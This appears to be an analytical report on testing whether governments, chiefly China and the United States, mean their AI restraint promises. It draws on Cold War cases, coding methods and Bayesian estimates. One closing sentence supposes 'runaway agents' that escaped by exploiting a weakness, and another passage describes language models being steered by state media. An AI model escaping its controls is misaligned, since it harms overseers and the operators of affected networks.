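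However, the United States gave up little. The Jupiters were obsolete, Kennedy had considered removing them before the crisis, and submarines carrying Polaris missiles could replace them. An observer could reasonably conclude that the United States would have withdrawn them within a few years anyway. The promise brought the withdrawal forward and tied it to a bargain with Moscow that Kennedy wanted to hide.

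#### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, looked after the treaty's official documents. It supported the ban at the United Nations and in its own press, and in 1975 it declared that it had no biological weapons.

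At almost the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed such weapons. The full programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote that his superiors assured staff that the Americans were secretly cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. They gave the same explanation to local residents and then to foreign governments, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to repeat it to scientists. Some Western experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson's team went to the city and mapped where the victims had been.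 Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the spores had spread through the air. By the time the team published its results in 1994, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible.

The Soviet government could say the same thing at home and abroad without slowing the programme. Citizens who believed in the ban had no part in it, and the scientists and officers who worked on the programme got their instructions in secret. A foreigner who compared twenty years of *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, with Soviet speeches at the UN would have found no difference between them on the ban.

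Gorbachev, who sincerely cut the army, also presided over this biological weapons programme. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a memorandum about it after the American and British ambassadors had complained. Gorbachev's record on tanks and missiles would have been a misleading guide to his government's conduct on biological weapons. It is safer to judge each promise by the leader's record on that subject than to decide that the leader is sincere in general.

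#### No first use

On 15 June 1982, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the United Nations a message from Leonid Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge took effect at once and did not depend on other countries doing the same. The United States and its NATO allies refused to match it because they relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter an attack by larger Soviet conventional forces.

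Soviet military literature had long stressed surprise, and many writers wanted to strike first if an enemy nuclear attack seemed imminent. After German reunification in 1990, researchers found East German files showing that the Warsaw Pact still practised early nuclear strikes in its 1980s exercises. The historian Beatrice Heuser, who examined these files in 1993, saw a clear mismatch between the plans and the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

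Some evidence points the other way. In July 1982 Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that the pledge would require stricter training and control to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, so the government did tell its own officers to expect changes. Soviet planners had also been paying more attention since the 1970s to fighting a long war without nuclear weapons. The exercises usually assumed that NATO was the aggressor and was about to use nuclear weapons. A general who fires because he believes the enemy is minutes from firing has broken the letter of the pledge, but he may not think he has.

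No war came, so nobody found out whether Soviet leaders would have kept their pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia abandoned it in 1993, when its conventional forces had become much weaker. That suggests the pledge had been easy to make while the Soviet Union expected to do well in a war without nuclear weapons, though it does not show that Brezhnev was lying in 1982.

### Pipes, Garthoff and what officers write

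Western specialists had already been arguing for years about whether Soviet military writing revealed the leadership's real intentions. In 1976 the historian Richard Pipes led Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy and concluded that the agency had underrated Soviet ambitions. He made the argument publicly in a July 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War".

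Pipes pointed out that American strategists expected a nuclear war to destroy both sides, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Soviet military texts, he argued, taught officers that the better-prepared side could win. He found five connected elements in these texts: striking first, having more weapons than the enemy, aiming at the enemy's weapons, combining nuclear and conventional forces, and protecting the country against retaliation. In this view, Brezhnev's reassuring speeches were meant for foreigners, unlike the manuals, which were written for the people who would fight.

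Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had taken part in arms control talks with the Soviet Union, replied in the journal *International Security* in 1978. He also relied on what Soviet officers told each other, but his source had a more restricted audience. The General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*, circulated only among Soviet officers until copies reached the West. Garthoff quoted articles in which officers accepted that neither side could escape devastating retaliation. The Soviet delegation had made the same point to the Americans at talks in Helsinki in 1969, when it said that starting a nuclear war would be suicidal.

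Garthoff explained the talk of victory as a matter of military duty. Political leaders decide whether to fight, he argued, and officers have to prepare to win if war comes. An army that taught its recruits that nuclear war was hopeless would have trouble with discipline. Pipes answered that a country that believed in mutual deterrence would not spend so heavily on civil defence and on large, accurate missiles that could destroy American ones. They were still arguing in 1982, when *Strategic Review* published a debate between them.

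The main question was what military manuals show about leaders' intentions. If officers write about winning because their leaders intend to fight, the manuals show that the diplomats' reassurances are false. But if every army writes this way, the manuals are not evidence of intentions, and they differ from diplomatic language only because officers and diplomats have different jobs. Comparing Soviet manuals with American ones would have helped, because American war plans also targeted Soviet weapons and sought an advantage if deterrence failed.

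Later evidence supported parts of both arguments. For a Pentagon study published in 1995, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers. They found that the military had planned to strike first if it was sure that an attack was coming. They also found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. General Adrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise at which the General Staff told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill about 80 million Soviet people. When officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button to launch a practice missile, he trembled and repeatedly asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

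Chinese officers' articles about AI and a battlefield "singularity" may likewise show what the leadership wants, or only what officers think their job requires.

### What the White House believed during the Berlin crisis

Archives can also show which signals officials took seriously at the time. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used over 18,000 declassified documents to study the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force American, British and French troops out of West Berlin. They examined whether public statements, private statements or deeds had more effect on the White House's view of Soviet resolve, meaning willingness to use force.

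Their April 2018 preprint describes the sources:

- For private statements, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting conversations with Soviet officials.
- For public statements, they used 10,715 translations of Soviet and East German broadcasts and press releases.
- For deeds, they searched *New York Times* coverage and found 91 hostile events, including the building of the Berlin Wall, missile tests and 81 cases of troops being held up on the road.
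- For American beliefs, they used 3,726 internal White House documents.

They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and labelled a sample by hand, according to whether each passage expressed Soviet willingness to use force or described a perception of it. They then trained a statistical model on the sample to label the rest. This let them count how many threats the Soviets made through each channel each week, and how many White House documents showed concern.

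In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents did so. The next table shows how much one additional event or threat raised that number in the preprint. The table includes only threats from senior Soviet figures. The ranges cover versions of the model with and without other political factors.

| Signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile event | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
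| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Deeds had the largest effect, and a private threat had roughly half the effect of a hostile event. The estimates for public threats were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Audience-cost theory, by contrast, suggests that public threats should have more effect than private ones, because a public threat is supposed to bind the leader who makes it.

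Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise in public statements. A government makes many public statements to many audiences, and together they seem unfocused or contradictory. Private messages are fewer and have one intended reader. Public statements did vary more than private ones in how threatening they were, even among senior officials. In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed exchanging private letters with Khrushchev partly because they could be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War.

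Officials sometimes compared audiences themselves. A White House document from November 1961 noted that Khrushchev had dwelt on the horrors of nuclear war in a speech that August, and that this was unusual for a domestic Soviet audience. The writer evidently thought a warning to Soviet citizens was more revealing than the same warning to Americans would have been.

Such readings can go badly wrong. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, so they dismissed a signal that he meant for them.

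The Berlin study is a limited guide to AI promises. It measures threats, and reassurances may work differently. Katagiri and Min sorted speakers by rank but not statements by audience, so they did not directly test whether addressing several audiences caused the noise. They also assume that when Soviet threats and American concern rose in the same period, the threats helped cause the concern. Most importantly, the study shows what persuaded the White House, and officials may have been persuaded by the wrong things. The Turkey promise reached Moscow privately and was true, but Soviet diplomats could give false assurances about biological weapons just as privately.

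### Why four cases cannot give an error rate

The four cases show that each combination of consistency and sincerity can happen. They can't provide an error rate, which is how often a government that is consistent about restraint turns out not to mean it, and how often one that contradicts itself does mean it. The cases were chosen to fill the table's four boxes, so the equal numbers come from its design.

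Suppose a historian listed 100 promises of restraint, 40 with consistent messages at home and abroad and 60 with divergent ones. If governments had kept 30 of the 40 and 15 of the 60, consistency would be a useful sign that a promise would be kept. If they had kept 30 of the 40 and 45 of the 60, it would be useless, because they would have kept three-quarters of the promises in each group. The four cases fit either outcome equally well.

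George's tally comes closer, since he started from the analysts' inferences and then checked whether they were right. But it covers one regime in one war, and the analysts were skilled and used everything they knew about Germany. It doesn't show how accurate they would have been if they had only compared domestic with foreign messages.

The historian's list would be hard to compile because missing evidence would distort it. The world learned the truth about Biopreparat because scientists defected and the Soviet state collapsed. If another government has broken a similar promise and kept the secret, the list would wrongly count that promise as kept. Any list drawn up before the participants began to talk about Kennedy's promise on Turkey would have omitted it, and other leaders may have kept secret promises that nobody has disclosed.

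## How should messages be compared, and how much should the result change a belief?

Even without a historical error rate, analysts can compare messages carefully enough to avoid mistaking a mistranslated word for a contradiction, and they can work out how much the result should change their beliefs.

### A procedure

These steps suit two analysts who both read Chinese and English.

1. **Write down the question and the dates before reading anything.** "Attitudes to AI" is too broad, because every government expresses both hope and worry. "Does the government accept a limit on how its own forces use AI?" can have an answer. Dates matter because official coverage comes in bursts. When the China Media Project counted front-page headlines in *People's Daily* over matching periods of more than six months, Xi's had fallen by 14% between 2023 and 2025. Party meetings had probably inflated the 2023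 figure, and a count of front-page photographs gave similar totals for both years. Anyone who relied on the headlines could have reported that Xi was fading, as some foreign newspapers were then suggesting.
2. **Match speakers by rank and office.** Compare Xi with Xi and Bessent with Bessent. If only a diplomat spoke abroad and only a general spoke at home, leave the pair out.
3. **Read the original language, and compare like with like.** A full text belongs beside a full text, and a news report beside a news report.
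4. **Rank the outlets by authority, and count each text once.** A speech that forty newspapers reprint is one statement. Li and colleagues note that removing every duplicate would cut their collection of state media articles by about half, to 58 million.
5. **Record what is present, what is prominent and what is missing.** A subject is prominent if it comes early or takes up much of the text. An omission means something only if texts of that kind usually mention the subject.
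6. **Have two people code the texts separately.** Each decides whether a statement accepts a limit, refuses one, expresses concern without a limit, or does none of these. They compare answers only at the end.
7. **Run the same comparison on a subject where the government's intentions are already known.** The difference found there is the baseline.

The coders' rate of agreement can overstate how reliable their judgments are, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 pairs of statements and agree on 85. If each calls 80 of the pairs consistent, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Their actual agreement is 17 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. The coders still disagree a good deal about what counts as a contradiction.

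China's drive to make its own advanced chips would serve as a baseline, since Beijing has announced it for years but Xi still left it out of his Shanghai speech. If he is no more silent about some aspect of AI safety than about chips, his silence probably reflects how he talks to foreigners about everything. A good test would also include a limit that the government is known to have kept, which is harder to find.

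### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared Chinese-language with English-language state coverage of AI. The closest is *Mixed Messages* (Cheng, 2025), a Princeton thesis that compares nearly a million articles from the home and overseas editions of *China Daily* between 2020 and 2024. Cheng used software to group the articles by topic and measure how favourably each edition described the same people and subjects. The home edition left out Western viewpoints and the bribery convictions of senior officials, and it portrayed Western and Taiwanese politicians far more negatively. The overseas edition answered Western criticism.

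These findings give a rough baseline for AI because the two editions differ even when no promise is involved. But *China Daily* is an English-language paper, so its home edition poorly represents what most Chinese people read. Zhang and Shaw's *Xi–Biden Summit coverage* compares *People's Daily* with *China Daily*, a more natural pairing, on the two leaders' meeting in November 2023.

Other work covers only one side of the comparison. *Seeing Bias at a Glance* (2025) measures sentiment on four Chinese state-backed news sites, all in English. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Van Noort, which found that Chinese state-aligned media covered AI with pride and optimism and almost never as a risk. If that were still true, it would cast doubt on how much of Xi's safety message reaches ordinary readers. But the analysis predates the party's safety language of 2025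 and 2026, and without matching English coverage it can't show whether messages at home and abroad differ.

Li and colleagues come closest to a model for the missing study. They compared Russian and Ukrainian state media, each in English and in its own language, and looked at Crimea, where both governments' positions are public. The software correctly found that the two sides took opposite stances. Their collection would be harder to use for China because it holds 2.35 million Chinese state media pages in English but only 419,000 in all other languages. The English pages run to mid-2025 and the rest stop in mid-2024, so neither set includes Xi's 2026 speeches.

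### Letting a language model do the work

A large comparison would be much cheaper if language models could do the translating and coding. They do well on factual tasks. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) had models extract the career histories of Chinese officials from an online encyclopedia. The leading models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than trained human coders did, and the best model cost $0.13 per official, compared with an estimated $6.25 for a human coder.

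Whether a sentence accepts a limit is a matter of judgement, and no published test seems to cover party texts about AI. The nearest tests give some grounds for caution:

- *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a collection of reporting on the war in Ukraine, needed Chinese articles in English. Its compilers found no ready benchmark for translating war news, so two native speakers judged ten Xinhua articles.
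- *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that even large ones may struggle with slang, new words and tone. Party prose has little slang, but its meaning often depends on small changes to a fixed phrase.
- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek Chat did markedly worse in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Training on propaganda aimed at foreigners might explain it, but the study could not rule out other causes.

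The last result matters most here because, if a model's answers change with the language, an analyst who uses it to read the Chinese and English versions of a statement may mistake the model's inconsistency for the government's. Chatbots also draw on different sources in different languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cited Chinese state-controlled outlets 2.5 times as often when answering Mandarin prompts as when answering English ones.

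It would be sensible to let a model find passages and sort them roughly, then have people who cannot see its labels judge the ones that matter. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025), which compared DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model for signs of Chinese propaganda, based its scoring on documented themes such as American decline, so that borderline cases did not depend on a researcher's impression. A study of leaders' statements about AI could likewise use a written list of what counts as accepting a limit.

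### False divergence

One source of false divergence is *anquan* (安全), the single Chinese word for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes safety, which concerns whether a system will harm the world around it, from security, which concerns whether threats in the world will harm the system. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have covered every hazard. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call both matters *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never whether the update system can resist attack.

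Zhao wants technical writers to use *anbao* (安保) for security, but would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. Until writers do this, translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) translates 安全可控, a phrase Xi used in Shanghai, as "secure and controllable", though it could also be "safe and controllable". If one translator wrote "safety" in a statement to the UN and another wrote "security" in an order to Chinese ministries, an English reader would think the government worried about rogue machines when speaking abroad and about spies when speaking at home, even though both texts used the same Chinese word. Carnegie Endowment (2024) avoids this by writing "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

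Comparing a summary with a full text causes a different error. Xinhua's English report of Xi's speech to scientists was only a news summary, while the full Chinese text was on sale as a booklet by 14 July, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). It is fairer to compare the summary with Xinhua's Chinese news report, which China Information News carried. Both reports open with self-reliance in science and technology.

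The Shanghai speech allows a stricter check. The English text, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), came out in full the day he spoke, and People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text the next morning. Differences between the two versions can't be due to length, occasion or speaker.

Genre is harder to correct for because no two occasions match exactly. One remedy is to compare each speech first with earlier speeches of the same kind, such as Xi's 2026 address to scientists with his 2024 one, and then look for themes that have become more prominent in one kind of speech but not the other. A theme that has always appeared in one kind and never in the other probably reflects the genre.

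Disagreement between factions can also make a government seem to have two messages. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories said at the Shanghai conference that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models openly, despite press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to the best ones. Graylin sees three possible explanations: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed with each other, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. Only the first would suggest that Xi's praise of openness concealed a settled plan, and even then the plan might have been made after the speech was drafted. The test is whether one office contradicts itself, as with Bessent and Trump in Washington.

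### False consistency

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024. The Chinese and English versions had matching content, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the pledge as showing a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States on the need for safeguards.

*How China Sees AI Safety* (Colville, 2025) compares the pledge with a binding domestic standard that China's internet regulator released the following March. Both call for red-teaming, in which developers test whether a model answers difficult questions safely. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, refreshed every month. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. In sample questions sold as a supplement, support for human rights is presented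 as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the pledge's signatories had helped to draft the standard.

Colville concludes that the pledge probably refers first to political security. That may go too far, since some of the 31 risks match international ones, and a company can test for those as well as for political security. But he does show that a pledge can match word for word in two languages and still leave open the main question of what a company would have to do to keep it.

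Even well-informed visitors disagree about what Chinese officials mean by *anquan*. Graylin left the Shanghai conference believing that regulators still meant security and control of information, and that laboratories gave little priority to loss of control. Triolo, at the same event, thought the meaning was beginning to widen, and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Disagreement like this between two coders is a useful result, because it shows that the phrase is too vague to count as evidence either way.

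Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what "safety" means in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which words occurred within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict.

| Texts from | Words most closely tied to "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|
| European Union | health, security, trustworthy AI |
| United States | robustness, reliability, risk mitigation |
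| China | stability, testing, rights and interests |

They argue that the EU, the United States and China are governing different things under the same vocabulary. The table supports a weaker claim, because their sources include an EU statute, an American executive order that Trump has since revoked, and Chinese rules for chatbot providers. Documents with different purposes would use different words even if their writers agreed about the dangers. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of counting how often two governments say "safety" and concluding that they are converging.

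Vague phrases such as "responsible", "beneficial" and "under human control" commit a government to nothing, so it can repeat them everywhere and appear consistent. Coders can identify such phrases by asking what conduct would break the promise. If they can't name any, they should record the phrase as empty, not consistent.

Repeated messages should be read with the same care. China Media Project described twin columns on AI at home and AI abroad, and editors who could stage those could also make messages match whenever it was useful.

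That becomes a serious problem once governments know that outsiders are comparing their messages. Nobody has documented a government matching its AI messages to pass such a test, but doing so would be easy if the home audience takes its real instructions from somewhere else. Analysts can make it harder by using texts that officials need for their work, such as procurement rules, and texts that predate public interest in such comparisons, but they still cannot see secret orders.

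A government could also try to influence the software an analyst uses. Li and colleagues gave language models state media articles to consult before answering questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether Beijing or Washington is being consistent may therefore get an answer influenced by that government's own media.

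### How far should the result move a belief?

In an invented example, 100 governments promise restraint on AI and 20 of them mean it. An analyst who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given government is sincere at 20%.

Suppose that 20 of 100 governments are sincere, and that sincere governments give consistent messages 60% of the time and insincere ones 30%. Then 12 of the 20 sincere governments and 24 of the 80 insincere ones are consistent. Since 12 of those 36 are sincere, finding consistency raises the chance of sincerity from 20% to 33%. Of the 64 inconsistent governments, 8 are sincere, so finding inconsistency lowers the chance to 12.5%.

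In this example, sincere governments are twice as likely as insincere ones to send consistent messages, which is fairly strong for evidence of this kind. An analyst who finds consistent messages should consider sincerity more likely than before, but still think the government is probably insincere.

If insincere governments learn to match their messages and do so 55% of the time, 44 of the 80 insincere governments are consistent. The chance that a government is sincere is then 12 in 56, or about 21%, if its messages are consistent, and 8 in 44, or about 18%, if they diverge. The comparison is nearly worthless, since either result leaves the analyst close to the initial 20%.

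| Sincere governments that look consistent | Insincere governments that look consistent | Belief after consistency | Belief after divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 55% | 21% | 18% |
| 56% | 38% | 27% | 15% |
| 40% | 50% | 17% | 23% |

The third row shows the effect of careless coding. It starts from the first row's 60% and 30% and assumes that coders mislabel one government in five, whether or not it is sincere. The belief rises to only 27%.

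In the last row, sincere leaders often hide their concessions from hawks at home, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey. Consistent messages would then be slight evidence against sincerity. Analysts who disagree about how often sincere leaders hide concessions will disagree about whether consistency counts for or against sincerity, and more speeches won't settle it.

The worst mistakes come from treating repetition as new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a government is sincere, then finds five consistent editorials, each twice as likely to appear if the government is sincere as if it is not. Treating the editorials as independent raises the chance to 89%. If all five followed a single instruction from the propaganda department, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance should rise only to 33%.

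The result also depends on the starting belief. An analyst who began at 50% would end at 67% after the same consistent messages that took the first analyst to 33%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether the government is probably sincere.

### Evidence that would add more

The most useful evidence is an action that an insincere government would rarely take. Suppose 40% of sincere governments, but only 4% of insincere ones, would visibly hold back an AI system that their own ministries wanted. An analyst who starts out 33% confident that a government is sincere should become 83% confident after seeing it do this. Not seeing it should lower the analyst's confidence only to 24%, because most sincere governments wouldn't have done it yet either. The calculation assumes that the government did not hold the system back merely to look consistent.

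Several kinds of evidence could come near to this strength:

- **A veto that somebody uses.** Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator of advanced models. He found little public sign that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings decide whether regulators approve them. A law giving it that power would be informative, and a refusal that delayed a national champion much more so. In the United States the equivalent would be a federal evaluator stopping a model that the Pentagon was waiting for.
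- **Alerts about incidents that the other side can detect for itself.** If Chinese network operators notice an intrusion by an American laboratory's agents, Beijing will know within days whether Washington reported it.
- **Access for outsiders.** Graylin suggests a jointly recognised set of safety tests, which would let each government check some results for itself.
- **Orders and budgets.** Hegseth's instruction on contract terms tells Beijing more about American military AI than an interview does, though Gorbachev's early budgets show how slowly spending can follow intentions.

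New institutions and declarations are weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere government also has reasons to create them. In 2025, China announced a network of safety bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether it showed a real national commitment or was "mostly talk". Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Beijing backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and proposed watching whether concrete commitments followed.

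### Can the two governments cooperate without settling the question?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argued in September 2026 that they can. Her case is that AI accidents and criminal misuse cross borders whatever each government intends, so the useful question is where cooperation benefits both. She sorts the risks into three groups:

- **Misuse by terrorists and criminals**, which she considers the most promising place to start. The governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
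- **Malfunctions of advanced systems**, where they could exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents.
- **Effects on society**, such as harm to children and lost jobs, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive.

She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build up from there.

In Shanghai, Graylin heard a related argument based on private international law, the rules courts use when a dispute involves more than one country's law. Countries with different laws can deal with each other if they agree on how their legal systems connect. For AI, that might mean a common list of incident types, a common reporting form and agreed thresholds for how urgently to respond. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their ships and aircraft from manoeuvring dangerously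 near each other. Graylin stresses that they signed it expecting to remain adversaries.

Some arithmetic supports Xiao. Suppose Washington gains 5 from an alert channel if Beijing uses it honestly and loses 0.5 if Beijing doesn't. The channel is worth having if the chance of honest use is above 9% (0.5 ÷ 5.5), and even the belief after divergence is higher than that. A joint freeze on training larger models might gain 5 if both sides complied and lose 10 if the other cheated, so it would need a chance above 67%, which consistent speeches alone won't produce. An agreement to accept each other's test results, with a gain of 6 if honoured and a loss of 2 if not, needs 25%. Of the three decisions, only this one would change if the belief moved from 20% to 33%. Even a government racing to develop AI can want a working alert channel, so the chance of honest use is probably higher than the chance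 that Beijing means to hold back.

Sceptics doubt that the risks are so small. As Graylin describes their argument, each opening requires little of Beijing but has serious consequences for Washington. Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists as a sign of good faith, which would transfer real capability in exchange for goodwill. Joint work on "safety" could also lend respectability to political censorship if the Chinese side uses its own meaning of *anquan*. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences, because an arrangement can be better than none and also give each side something new to check. Whether he is right depends on the terms of each deal, since removing a company from a sanctions list may concede much more than agreeing on a shared list of incident types.

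A second objection comes from Xiao's own article, where she writes that official progress probably needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks. She thinks some trust is necessary, though only a little. Two months later Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and they met anyway. This suggests that holding a meeting takes little trust, but sharing anything sensitive may take much more. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao, in the June report by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, names verification and a lasting shortage of strategic trust as obstacles on nuclear and military AI. He advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share in that area before attempting substantive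 military talks.

Each side distrusts the other. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Graylin himself thinks Washington lacks both the officials to run a technical arrangement and the political support to sustain one.

How much the other side must trust an alert depends on what is in it. Xiao warns that when trust is low, each side may mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert containing only "this was an accident" won't prevent that, since an attacker would send the same one. If the alert lists the network addresses the runaway agents used, the time they escaped and the weakness they exploited, the other side's engineers can check those details against their own records.
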